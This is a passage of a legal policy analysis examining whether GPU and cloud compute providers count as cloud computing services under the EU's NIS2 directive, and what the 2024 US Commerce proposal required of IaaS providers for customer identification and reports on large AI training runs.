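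The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included "on-demand self-service" in its 2011 definition of cloud computing, and other texts adapted this idea. The texts differ in how much the provider's staff may do.

| Text | Wording | Provider involvement allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST SP 800-145, core definition | "minimal management effort or service provider interaction" | Some, if minimal |
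| NIST SP 800-145, self-service characteristic | "automatically without requiring human interaction with each service provider" | No human contact needed |
| ISO/IEC 17788, core definition | "self-service provisioning and administration on-demand" | No explicit limit |
| ISO/IEC 17788, self-service characteristic | "automatically or with minimal interaction with the cloud service provider" | Some, if minimal |
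| ISO/IEC 22123-1, core definition | Same as ISO/IEC 17788 | No explicit limit |
| NIS2, Article 6(30) | "on-demand administration" | No explicit limit |
| NIS2, recital 33 | "without any human interaction by the cloud computing service provider" | None in the situation it describes |
| Data Act, Article 2(8) | "minimal management effort or service provider interaction" | Some, if minimal |

Recital 33 is the strictest of these because it describes self-service as "without any" human interaction, where NIST has "without requiring human interaction". Its sentence on self-service otherwise closely follows NIST's, including the examples of server time and network storage.

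NIST's wording is less strict in practice than it looks. Simmon accepts a service where the customer orders through an automated interface and the provider's employees then set up the machines by hand. Even a ticketing system can qualify if the provider delivers as fast as its service agreement promises. Approvals inside the customer's own organisation don't affect whether a service qualifies. The recital may also allow manual work by the provider's staff, since a technician who plugs in cables is not interacting with the customer.

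Recital 33 cites ISO/IEC 17788 only for the meaning of the service models, such as infrastructure as a service, and the deployment models, such as private cloud. The recital follows ISO in listing "Network as a Service", which is not one of NIST's three service models. But it covers self-service in a separate sentence that doesn't refer to the standard, so the citation alone doesn't justify reading ISO's more relaxed version of self-service into NIS2.

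ISO/IEC 22123-1 has since replaced ISO/IEC 17788 (ISO/IEC, 2023). The main changes include a new definition of hybrid cloud, but not of cloud computing. Recital 33 cites the 2014 edition by year, so the old text is probably still the relevant one for NIS2.

ISO's core definition mentions provisioning and administration separately, but Article 6(30) kept only administration. In ordinary language, a developer with a year-long lease administers its cluster on demand, since it can restart servers or reinstall their software at any hour without asking anyone. It did not provision the cluster on demand, because it had to negotiate a contract first. A leased cluster therefore meets the on-demand administration element if "administration" means running the machines, but may not meet it if the word means obtaining them, as the recital suggests.

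The Data Act of 2023, among other things, makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. CMS quotes the draft Act's definition, which has the same "on-demand administration" and "broad remote access" as NIS2. In the final Article 2(8), lawmakers replaced those words with ones very close to NIST's core definition, so a "data processing service" can involve a small amount of provider interaction.

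This could mean that EU lawmakers deliberately chose a stricter test in NIS2. But a recital to the Data Act describes self-provisioning without human interaction as a form of "minimal interaction", so the drafters may have thought the two wordings meant much the same thing. The Data Act is weak evidence either way, since lawmakers adopted it a year after NIS2 for a different purpose.

### How much a recital counts

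The strictest wording on self-service is in a recital, so its effect depends on how the EU Court of Justice treats recitals. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the Court held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a recital cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a recital cannot justify interpreting a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

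A recital therefore matters most when the article is vague, and "on-demand administration" is vague, so a court could reasonably turn to recital 33 for help. Under that recital, the customer's ability to provision capacity without human interaction by the provider "could be described as on-demand administration", which is rather tentative wording. The wording for the other terms is firmer; "scalable", for example, "refers to" flexible allocation.

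The tentative wording supports treating self-provisioning as a clear example of on-demand administration while leaving open whether other arrangements qualify. Schütze treats self-provisioning as a requirement, so a service fails the condition if the customer has to ask for capacity and the provider decides whether to grant it. Whether services with quotas or manual approval meet the condition depends largely on which reading is better.

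The Court also considers a provision's context and purpose. The purpose of NIS2 favours a broad reading, since an outage or a data leak does the same damage whether the customer ordered its servers through a website or through a salesperson. The context favours a narrower reading because the directive has a separate category for data centre services, so a court could keep an important facility under the cybersecurity rules without interpreting "cloud" broadly.

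National law doesn't settle the question either. According to BvD, the German government's draft law to implement NIS2 copied the definition almost word for word, as did a German law on health data. German courts still have to interpret these laws in line with the directive. Two national authorities could classify the same kind of cluster differently until the Court of Justice rules on a case.

### Data centre services and managed services

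Article 6(31) of NIS2 defines a data centre service as one that covers structures for housing, connecting and operating computing equipment, along with the power supply and cooling. The definition does not require elasticity, sharing or self-service. Under Recital 35, the directive should cover data centre services that are not cloud computing services. The recital excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so Meta's data centres would not be covered to the extent that Meta uses them for itself.

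Colocation is the standard example of a data centre service. A provider that owns a building and leases a fixed cluster inside it would probably also count as offering a data centre service, even if the lease is too rigid to count as cloud computing.

Article 6(39) defines a managed service provider as a company that helps to install, manage, operate or maintain computer systems, on the customer's premises or remotely. A firm whose engineers keep a developer's cluster running might well qualify, but so might an IT company that looks after a dentist's computers, if the company is large enough. The category is therefore far too wide to serve as the basis for a know-your-customer duty.

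Some GPU companies could fall between these categories. Suppose a company owns 5,000 accelerators, keeps them in another company's building, and leases them all to one developer for two years. The lease may not be elastic enough to count as cloud computing, and the building's owner provides the data centre service. If the developer's own engineers manage the machines, the GPU company may not be a managed service provider either.

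Under NIS2, it seldom matters which of these labels applies. Annex I lists all three types of company as highly critical, and the same size and jurisdiction rules apply to them. A provider that successfully argued that it was a data centre and not a cloud would still have to manage cybersecurity risks and report incidents. But if a know-your-customer duty covered only "cloud computing service providers", the same argument could exempt the provider entirely.

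### Size and location

A service that meets the definition may still be outside NIS2 if its provider is small. The directive uses the size limits in a 2003 Commission recommendation, under which a company is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and either its annual turnover or its balance sheet total is at most €10 million.

GPU companies can have very few employees and a lot of expensive equipment, so the financial limits matter more for them. A ten-person company with 504 chips in 63 servers, the size of the production cluster described earlier, would have about €25 million of equipment if each server cost €400,000. If it rented out every chip all year at €3 an hour, its turnover would be about €13 million and NIS2 would apply. At €2 an hour, the same hardware would bring in about €9 million and the company would count as small.

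A provider with 10,000 chips would be far above the limit at either price, so the size rule shouldn't exclude many companies that can host the largest training runs. But coverage could start late, because under the recommendation a company generally loses its small status only after exceeding the limits for two consecutive accounting periods. An existing small firm that installs a very large cluster could complete several training runs for customers while it still counts as small, unless it belongs to a larger group, whose figures usually count toward the limits too.

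Member states can include smaller companies in certain cases, such as when a company is the only national provider of an essential service or when its failure could seriously affect public safety. These exceptions mostly concern what happens if a service is disrupted, so a small provider that runs a reliable cluster but serves a dangerous customer wouldn't clearly meet any of them.

The directive applies to companies that provide services or carry out activities in the EU. Cloud providers, data centre providers and managed service providers all fall under the jurisdiction of the member state where they have their main establishment, which is normally where they take their cybersecurity decisions. If a company takes those decisions outside the EU, or if the place cannot be determined, jurisdiction goes to the member state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that,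 where it has the establishment with the most employees.

A provider that offers services in the EU but has no establishment there must appoint a representative in one of the EU countries it serves, and that country becomes responsible for it. If the provider appoints nobody, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it. A data centre in Texas could therefore come under NIS2 when its owner rents it to a French developer, though a regulator would find it much harder to inspect than a data centre in Marseille.

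### The 2026 proposal to amend NIS2

In January 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out targeted changes to NIS2. Although the Commission promised to clarify the directive's scope and definitions, the proposal would not change Article 6(30). It would add only two definitions to Article 6, one for "small mid-cap" companies and one for submarine data cables and related infrastructure. Its clarifications of scope mostly concern other industries, such as healthcare, electricity and chemicals.

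The small mid-cap category would cover companies somewhat larger than medium-sized ones. These companies would generally count as "important" entities and no longer as "essential" ones, so they would face lighter supervision. A growing GPU provider could benefit, but the directive would still cover it.

The proposal would also require any essential or important entity that offers services in the EU but has no establishment there to appoint a representative. Cloud providers already have this duty. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Targeted Amendments to NIS2 to Simplify Compliance* (2026) criticises the new wording as unclear.

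The European Commission also wants to stop member states from adding technical, methodological or sectoral requirements to the Article 21 security measures for companies that its implementing rules already cover, including cloud providers. If this change is adopted, a member state that justified customer checks as a stricter cybersecurity rule under Article 5 would probably breach the directive, and would need to base the checks on some other law.

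The Parliament and the Council had not adopted the proposal by mid-June 2026, according to *NIS2 Addresses EU Compliance Gaps* (2026), a blog post by the compliance company Bright Defense. Once the amendments entered into force, member states would have 12 months to write them into national law.

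## Is a provider still covered if it uses quotas or approves customers by hand?

A provider that caps how much capacity each account can use, or whose staff vet new customers, probably still offers a cloud computing service under NIS2. A provider whose staff approve every order for capacity may not. The uncertainty comes from the self-service element of the definition, "on-demand administration", which lawyers can read strictly or in light of the law's purpose. Guidance from Belgian, Dutch and German authorities doesn't settle which reading is right.

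The question matters especially for GPU providers, because powerful chips are scarce and expensive. Quotas keep one customer from taking all of them, and manual approval helps keep out fraudsters who would run up a large bill and not pay it.

### The strict reading

On the strict reading, which Bernd Schütze sets out in his article for BvD, a service isn't cloud computing if customers have to request capacity and the provider decides whether to grant it. It doesn't matter whether the provider charges for the capacity.

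The drafting history gives him some support. The 2016 definition had no self-service element, so lawmakers presumably added one for a reason. If a customer could satisfy it just by logging in and restarting servers, it would add little to "broad remote access". Lawmakers also had a chance to drop it. In March 2022, Walden and Michels criticised the draft of NIS2 for requiring self-service and "distributed" resources. The final text makes distribution optional but keeps the self-service element.

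CMS also associates quotas with classic hosting, where a customer that used up its allocation had to move to a bigger package. Cloud customers can usually start using a new service within minutes, without first increasing a quota. But CMS is describing the market here, not proposing a legal test.

The main weakness in Schütze's argument is that he doesn't explain why other arrangements can't qualify as on-demand administration. He moves from the recital's tentative "could be described as" to the conclusion that on-demand administration "therefore means" self-provisioning.

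Schütze's test would also exclude too much if a court applied it literally. Every cloud provider decides whether to grant a request, if only because its software refuses when no servers are free. The English recital avoids this problem by ruling out only *human* interaction by the provider. The version Schütze quotes lacks the word "human", so a quota increase that software approves could fail his test and still satisfy the English text. All language versions of an EU law have equal status, and when they differ, the Court of Justice looks at the law's purpose and general scheme.

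### The purposive reading

Article 6(30) covers a service that "enables" on-demand administration, and recital 33 describes a "capability" of the customer. Both words allow for a limit on each customer's capacity. A company with a quota of 64 GPUs can start eight at 3 a.m., add 40 an hour later and then release them all without involving anyone at the provider. It needs permission to start a 65th, but within that limit it is still provisioning capacity for itself.

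Lawmakers also wrote in recital 34 that they expected new kinds of cloud service to appear as customers' needs changed. This makes it less likely that they meant to require one way of placing orders.

The directive's security purpose also favours this reading, since a break-in does as much harm however the customer placed its order. On the strict reading, a provider that takes orders through a website could fall outside the definition of a cloud service just by switching to phone orders.

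Walden and Michels could not see why the definition needed a self-service element. They suggested that lawmakers might have seen self-provisioning as a security risk, but they couldn't tell which services the element would exclude. They also argued that self-service should make it easier for customers to switch providers. If so, customers of a provider that handles orders by hand are probably more dependent on it. One of EU lawmakers' original reasons for regulating cloud providers was that users might lack alternatives, and that reason applies at least as strongly to such a provider.

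A court can't rely on the law's purpose alone, because it may not ignore the self-service element in the article. Fines are another reason to interpret the article cautiously. NIS2 requires member states to allow maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover for the most important companies, and courts are usually reluctant to extend a duty in ways a company could not have foreseen.

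The phone-number argument is stronger for a know-your-customer duty that covered only cloud providers than for NIS2 itself. Under NIS2, a provider that didn't count as a cloud provider would often have much the same security duties under another category.

The purposive reading seems better when a provider sets quotas or vets new customers, because customers can still provision capacity themselves afterwards. The strict reading seems better when staff decide on every request, because customers then have no self-service.

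### What the authorities have published

Belgium's cybersecurity authority, the CCB, has published fairly detailed guidance, most recently in January 2026. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) NIS2 in Belgium* concludes that NIS2 defines cloud providers "in a broad way". The FAQ repeats recital 33 in full, but its section on cloud providers doesn't discuss quotas or staff approval.

The CCB also repeats the European Commission's examples of infrastructure services from its 2020 impact assessment for the directive, which include AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Compute Engine, DigitalOcean and Rackspace. AWS, Azure and Google all use quotas, so the Commission presumably did not think that a quota alone takes a service out of the definition. The list is less helpful for large clusters because it names brands, not particular contracts. The Commission also described infrastructure services as "virtualized",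 which doesn't fit bare metal well, although the CCB stresses that the examples are not exhaustive.

The Dutch government's cloud glossary, *Cloud definities en begrippenlijst* (Stoelinga, 2026), follows NIST and requires all five of its characteristics, including self-service, but it defines self-service less strictly. A short definition requires that customers obtain capacity without human interaction, while a fuller one rules out only *appreciable* interaction with the provider's staff. Stoelinga also treats ISO's "minimal interaction" as synonymous. A quick approval would therefore probably be acceptable, but weeks of negotiation would not.

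The glossary has a different aim from NIS2. Its drafters worried that suppliers would label ordinary data centre services as "cloud", and that public bodies would not get the level of service they expected. A buyer has more reason than a security regulator to insist on real self-service. The glossary also does not come from the likely supervisor. NCSC's *Doorverwijsboom Cyberbeveiligingswet* (2026), a referral chart from the Dutch cybersecurity centre, appears to assign supervision of cloud providers to another body, the RDI.

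Germany's Federal Office for Information Security uses the ISO definition, according to its *Cloud Computing Basics* page. The page's reference to self-service *provisioning* slightly favours the strict reading, but the page is only a general introduction to cloud computing.

At EU level, ENISA's *Implementing Guidance* (2024), a consultation draft, covers security measures such as multi-factor authentication and physical access control. It will mostly help providers that already know they have to comply.

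The Belgian, Dutch and German definitions don't settle whether a provider is still covered if it uses quotas or manual approval. The Belgian view matters little for a provider that answers to another member state. Ireland's view could matter more, because Google and Microsoft have their European headquarters in Dublin and would answer to the Irish authorities if they take their cybersecurity decisions there. Only the Court of Justice can give an interpretation that binds every national authority.

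### Four moments of human involvement

A provider's staff may get involved when a customer opens an account, asks for a higher quota or signs a reservation, or every time the customer wants capacity. The effect on self-service differs a lot between these cases.

**Opening an account.** A provider might check a new customer's company registration and phone a director before activating the account. This is human interaction, but the customer isn't provisioning anything yet. Recital 33 concerns obtaining capacity, such as server time, which the customer can do alone once the account is open. The provider should therefore still be covered under both readings. It would be rather absurd for a provider to fall outside NIS2 because it vets customers, since NIS2 allows vetting as a precaution against break-ins.

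Suppose the company with 64 GPUs asks to raise its quota to 512, and an employee takes two days to approve the request. On the strict reading, the element is missing because the customer had to request capacity and the provider decided whether to grant it. On the purposive reading, the element is present because the customer waits only once and then starts and stops all 512 GPUs by itself.

Under the strict reading, the company's first 64 GPUs would be a cloud service and the other 448 would not, even though it uses the same website and the same kind of server before and after the increase. Article 6(30) defines a service, not a customer's allowance, so it's more natural to classify the service as a whole.

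The purposive reading is harder to apply when the starting quota is zero, because a new customer can't use any GPUs until the provider approves. It still works if approval lets the customer use GPUs up to a generous cap without asking again. But it is weaker if staff set each quota to exactly the amount the customer wants to buy, because approving the quota is then little different from approving an order.

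When a customer reserves compute, the two sides often negotiate the price, dates and size of the reservation before the customer gets anything. Once the contract starts, the customer usually runs the machines itself. Because the customer did not obtain the machines on demand, the purposive reading has to rest on the ordinary meaning of "administration", which is managing the machines.

A service is not self-service in any normal sense if a customer must email an engineer, who may refuse, whenever it wants ten more servers. Simmon's guide to the NIST definition allows a ticketing system if the provider delivers as quickly as it has promised. But carrying out an order is different from deciding whether to accept it. Slow manual work by staff is easier to reconcile with the purposive reading than a fresh decision on every order.

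### How providers handle large orders

As of 2025, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all capped the number of GPU servers an account could run, and new accounts often started with a cap of zero for the most powerful types. Customers requested increases online. Software approved some requests, and staff reviewed others, particularly large ones.

Reserving capacity didn't always involve a salesperson. AWS let customers book GPU servers online for set dates, in reservations it called Capacity Blocks. A block could include up to 64 servers, usually with eight GPUs each, and last up to about six months. Google also let customers request capacity for a future date, but could review a request before approving it.

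Specialist GPU companies differed just as much. Lambda sold clusters of up to several hundred GPUs through its website. CoreWeave relied far more on negotiated deals, and committed contracts made up 96 percent of its 2024 revenue, according to its 2025 share prospectus. Customers with such contracts pay for capacity whether or not they use it.

Providers often revise their terms, so the details may have changed since 2025, but the commercial reasons behind them should last longer. A provider loses little if a customer rents eight GPUs for an afternoon and never comes back. To supply 50,000 GPUs, it may have to borrow money and build a data centre, so it will want a signed contract first.

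### Eight cases

The table applies the two readings to eight kinds of supply. The middle columns cover only on-demand administration, and the last column lists other reasons the service may not count as cloud computing.

| Case | Strict reading | Purposive reading | Other obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-demand instances within the default quota | Met | Met | None |
| Quota raised automatically | Met if only human involvement counts | Met | None |
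| Quota raised by staff | Not met for the extra capacity | Met | None |
| Reserved cluster that the customer runs itself | Not met if negotiated | Probably met | Elasticity |
| Single-tenant bare-metal cluster | Not met if negotiated | Probably met | Elasticity |
| Colocation | Not met | Not met | Not a digital service |
| Public supercomputer with reviewed allocations | Not met | Unclear | Payment, elasticity |
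| Reseller or marketplace | Met if customers order online without staff | Met if customers can manage capacity themselves | Which company is the provider |

The readings agree on the most ordinary cloud service and on colocation, and disagree about most of what lies between them.

For the **reserved cluster** and the **bare-metal cluster**, how the customer orders matters more than the technology. Customers can rent whole physical servers by the hour through a website, with no more help than they would need to rent a virtual machine. Stoelinga notes that the NIST definition doesn't prescribe a specific technology. A cluster designed around one developer's model is less likely to qualify as a cloud service, because the Dutch glossary excludes infrastructure with a specific solution for each workload. Even on the purposive reading, a year-long lease of a fixed number of servers has the elasticity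 problem.

A colocation customer can manage its servers whenever it likes, but the servers are its own, and the building's owner supplies a data centre service. NIS2 exempts data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, but the CCB doesn't apply this exemption when one company in a group supplies another. An AI developer therefore couldn't use the exemption to avoid NIS2 in Belgium by moving its data centres into a sister company. The sister company would still be a data centre provider, though not necessarily a cloud provider.

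**Public supercomputers** combine human review with automatic allocation. EuroHPC, the EU's joint organisation for supercomputing, awards large amounts of computing time after experts assess applications. A successful research team gets a budget of computing hours and submits jobs to a queue, and software starts each job when machines become free. This resembles a quota that staff have raised, except that the team may have to wait each time it submits a job.

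The strict reading excludes the supercomputer because a panel decides who gets capacity. On the purposive reading, the queue might be enough to meet this part of the definition, but the centre may still not be covered if it doesn't normally charge for computing time. This gap is less worrying for a know-your-customer duty than the other gaps, since applicants have to explain who they are and what they want to compute before they get any time.

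A reseller can provide the self-service while another company runs the hardware. Suppose a data centre company leases 2,000 GPUs to a reseller under a negotiated contract, and the reseller rents them out by the hour on its website. On the strict reading, only the reseller offers on-demand administration. The duty to check customers would then fall on the reseller, which may have only a handful of staff.

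Conversely, if a reseller rents GPUs from an ordinary cloud company but approves each of its own customers' orders by hand, the cloud company is covered and the reseller may not be. The cloud company's customer is the reseller, so it could check the reseller's identity perfectly and still not know who is using its chips.

The Dutch glossary distinguishes a broker from a marketplace. A broker that combines services from several companies and supplies them itself becomes the customer's provider. A marketplace may simply bring buyer and seller together and have no role once the customer starts using the service. Regulators would need to look at who gives the customer access, not just who took the order.

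### Coverage may be weakest for the largest training runs

If a know-your-customer duty used the NIS2 definition and courts read it strictly, it would cover a student who rents eight GPUs online but could miss a company that leases a whole data centre. If the duty also had a computing threshold, the student would be exempt too. A specialist provider that sells small amounts online and large clusters by contract would then have to check almost none of its customers.

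Customers can place fairly large orders through self-service, but these are still small compared with a frontier training run. If one AWS Capacity Block contained 512 H100s, they would need more than four and a half years to do the work that Meta's 16,000 H100s did in 54 days of training Llama 3. A customer could narrow the gap with newer chips or several blocks, but still couldn't get anything like the hundreds of thousands of chips at Project Rainier this way.

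The big cloud companies may be an exception. AWS offers many services that meet the definition on any reading, so it remains a cloud provider even if some of its reserved clusters aren't cloud services. NIS2's security duties apply to the systems a covered company uses for its operations and services generally. A know-your-customer duty could likewise cover all of a cloud provider's compute customers, or only those using its cloud services. The strict reading would leave a much bigger gap in coverage if the duty covered only customers of cloud services.

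A company that only leases large clusters has no such safety net. A company with 20,000 GPUs and four customers, each on a two-year contract for 5,000, would have no cloud customers under the strict reading. Under the purposive reading, it would pass the self-service test but could still fall outside the definition because its clusters aren't elastic. Interpreting on-demand administration more generously would therefore not close the gap by itself.

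In practice, large customers are also harder to overlook. Anthropic's use of Project Rainier is public knowledge, and a provider will normally check whether a customer can pay before signing a two-year contract. The gap is more serious for less familiar customers with medium-sized clusters, such as a new company with foreign investors that leases 5,000 GPUs and pays in advance. The provider knows the name on the contract and has been paid, so it may have little commercial reason to ask who owns the company.

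### Could checking customers take a provider out of scope?

On the strict reading, a know-your-customer duty could in theory exempt the providers that comply with it. Suppose the law requires cloud providers to have an employee review any customer that wants more than 1,000 GPUs. A provider that complies no longer offers on-demand administration for these large requests, because an employee decides whether to grant them. The law then no longer covers the provider, so it can stop the reviews. But once it stops, customers can again obtain capacity by themselves, and the law applies again.

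Whether this happens depends on when the provider reviews the customer. If the provider checks customers only when they open an account, there is no circle. An employee checks the customer's company papers, and the customer can then start and stop servers without further contact. This should satisfy even Schütze's test, because the customer has asked for an account and not for capacity.

When a developer leases a whole cluster, though, it may open its account and order the entire capacity in a single contract. Moving the check to account opening doesn't help in that case. But the check doesn't cause the problem either, because the negotiated contract already casts doubt on whether the service is self-service.

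The circularity is most plausible for a duty that depends on how much computation a customer uses. Egan and Heim propose that providers complete their checks before a customer's total computation crosses a threshold. A small customer might open an account with an email address and a credit card, grow for a year, and then need a full review before it could continue. An employee would then have to approve the customer before it got more capacity, just as when staff raise a quota by hand.

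A court would probably find that the provider is still covered. The Court of Justice prefers interpretations that keep EU law effective, so it would be unlikely to let a provider escape a duty by carrying out the check that the duty requires. It could assess the service as the provider would offer it without the compulsory check. It could also classify the service as a whole, since most customers would never reach the threshold and would continue to provision capacity themselves.

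Providers could avoid most of the difficulty themselves. A provider could invite customers that expect to grow to complete the full check when they join, and then let software raise their quotas. It could also recheck a customer's ownership in the background while the customer kept using the servers. Staff would have to interrupt self-service only if they found a problem, such as an owner on a sanctions list.

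Deliberate avoidance is a bigger risk than accidental circularity. A provider could try to escape the duty by requiring a phone call and a staff decision for every order above the threshold, then arguing that these orders no longer involve a cloud service. This would be a small burden, because customers of that size often negotiate with a salesperson anyway. A provider that also wanted an assurance level so that it could sell to governments might hesitate, but a company that rents clusters only to private AI developers would not have that reason to keep self-service.

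## What did the earlier US proposals ask of cloud providers?

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a large AI model. The proposal covered services on which customers run their own software, however they order them, including by phone. Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised the rule. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill imposing a narrower duty on operators of very large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it.

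### From hackers to AI training

The federal proposal started as a response to hacking. Attackers were renting American servers, using them for theft or espionage, and moving on before investigators could identify them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not track their customers' identities. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September and received 21.

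President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added AI by directing Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person used a US provider to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It also called for US providers to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers. Commerce implemented both orders in a single proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

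The rule therefore targeted both hackers, who may need only one cheap server for an afternoon, and AI developers, who may need tens of thousands of chips for months. Because almost any server is useful to a hacker, the identity checks had no minimum size. Much of the later criticism was about this lack of a minimum.

### A definition without self-service

The proposal defines an IaaS product as one that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". The customer typically controls the operating system and applications but not most of the hardware.

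This wording closely follows NIST's description of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). But NIST treats IaaS as one kind of cloud computing, so a service must also have the five essential characteristics of cloud computing, including self-service and elasticity, which the US definition leaves out. The year-long lease of 500 bare-metal servers, which may be too rigid to count as cloud computing under NIS2, would easily count as IaaS under the US definition.

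| Service | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual machines, including free trials | Yes | The definition names them |
| Bare-metal servers | Yes | The definition names them |
| Reserved cluster | Yes, if the customer runs its own software | The length of the contract and the way of ordering don't matter |
| Content delivery networks, proxy services, domain name resolution | Yes, according to Commerce | The customer uses hardware that another company controls |
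| Domain name registration | No | It provides no computing resources |
| Colocation | Probably not | The customer controls the hardware |
| Finished applications, such as webmail | Probably not | The software is predefined |

One of Commerce's examples supports this reading of colocation. In it, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment in a building that a third company owns. The company doing the training has to report it, and the example gives the building's owner no duty. The proposal would have required cloud providers, but not domain registrars, to check their customers, which is the reverse of NIS2.

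The duties applied to any "US person" offering IaaS, including American resellers and small firms. Commerce excluded foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order. An American cloud company's separately incorporated Irish subsidiary would therefore not have been a US provider, but it could have counted as a foreign reseller if it resold its parent's capacity.

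### Checking foreign customers

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme, suited to its size, services and risks. The provider would first have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the remaining identification duties fell away. If not, it had to obtain the following:

- the customer's name and address, and for a company, the jurisdiction where it was incorporated
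- the names of the beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with dates and times

The proposal defined beneficial owners the way US banking rules do, including the 25 percent ownership threshold. If five people each owned 20 percent of a company, none would reach the threshold, and the provider would have to identify only those with substantial control.

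The provider then had to verify the foreign customer and its foreign owners, using documents, other methods or both, until it reasonably believed it knew who they were. Commerce left out national identification numbers, which US banks collect, because public feedback persuaded it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome. The provider also didn't have to ask what the customer wanted the computing power for.

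Providers had to specify in their programmes when they would refuse or close an account if the checks failed, and when the customer could keep using it under restrictions or closer monitoring. They also had to recheck customers periodically, require them to report new owners, and keep records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

A provider could apply for an exemption by showing that it had a good system for detecting and stopping abuse. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared information with other providers. The exemption didn't cover the reports on AI training.

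### Resellers, annual certification and special measures

The provider would have had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran a similar identification programme, and to give Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller wasn't running one, and knew that the reseller hadn't fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This would have partly closed the gap that resellers create.

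Every year, the provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its programme. On the proposed form, it would also state how many IaaS customers it had, list its foreign resellers, give details of any foreign accounts it hadn't verified, and describe how it detected large training runs. A new provider would have to file its first certification before opening an account for any foreign customer.

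Commerce could also impose two "special measures". One would ban or restrict accounts for customers in a country where a significant number of people used US IaaS for cyberattacks, or supplied it to others who did. The other would target particular foreign persons. Commerce had to consider the harm to legitimate business before choosing a measure, and either one would expire after a year unless Commerce renewed it. Neither measure depended on AI training, so neither would have covered a foreign developer with no link to cyberattacks.

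The maximum civil fine per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a $1 billion cluster contract, the fine could reach $2 billion. A deliberate violation could also lead to up to 20 years in prison.

### Reports on large training runs

A provider had to report any deal with a foreign person that led, or might lead, to the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty depended on what the provider knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability that a deal met these conditions. A provider couldn't avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts.

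The proposal covered models with the technical characteristics of a "dual-use foundation model" or with other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters and potentially dangerous abilities. To be covered, a model also had to be capable of helping with cyberattacks, such as by finding software vulnerabilities or generating disinformation. The proposal gave no number for "large", and Commerce would publish the precise technical conditions later and update them as technology changed.

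Executive Order 14110 set a temporary test for models, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. A model met the test if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster in a single data centre with very fast networking and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. It would have to identify the customer, estimate the total number of operations, give the start and end dates, name the type of accelerator, and describe how the developer protects the finished model. It would also have to list certain security breaches from the previous four years. A foreign reseller would send its report to the US provider, which would pass it on to Commerce.

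In one of Commerce's examples, a US cloud company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in computing credits. It would have to report once it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits for such a model. In another, a model becomes more capable than planned during training, so the duty could begin partway through. The provider wouldn't have to stop the training or wait for permission. The government would learn about the run but would need some other power to prevent it.

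### Objections to the rule's breadth and cost

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, thought the definition of IaaS could cover almost any internet service. Commerce hadn't defined "predefined", so a company that hosted blogs or stored family photos might have to check its customers. Commerce had said it wanted a broad definition because attackers could use many kinds of service.

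The coalition's most extreme example, a website with a comment box, seems far-fetched. Its objection to covering content delivery networks is stronger. These networks keep copies of web pages close to readers, and a customer that only stores pages there isn't running its own software, so Commerce's explanation appears to cover more than the definition does. These objections matter little for AI training, since a developer renting a GPU cluster almost always runs its own software.

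A more serious problem was that a provider can't know which customers are foreign without asking everyone. Commerce partly accepted this when it explained the rule. Providers would collect basic information from all prospective customers but would generally have to verify only the foreign ones. The coalition expected cautious providers to verify Americans too.

The two sides also disagreed sharply about the cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated a total cost of between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range was so wide partly because Commerce didn't know how many firms resold IaaS. Its low estimate assumed 25 affected companies, while its high estimate added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country. The coalition thought a different census category, with more than 17,000 firms, fitted better.

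Commerce expected each check to take 20 minutes, which the coalition estimated would cost $39. The coalition compared this with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 per review. Banks often look into where a client's money comes from as well as who the client is, so the comparison probably overstates the cost of checking a simple cloud account. But 20 minutes seems too short to check a foreign company with several layers of ownership.

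The number of customers matters even more. Commerce assumed that a provider would open between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year. If a large provider opened 100,000, even 20-minute checks would take about 33,000 hours, or the work of roughly 18 full-time employees. A rule limited to customers renting thousands of accelerators would avoid nearly all of this work, but it would miss the hackers Commerce first designed the checks to catch.

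Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was especially worried that small providers would need new compliance staff. The Commerce Department had considered exempting small firms but decided against it because attackers could use them instead. Its proposal would have let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme, which would have saved them some work.

### Resellers and what providers can see

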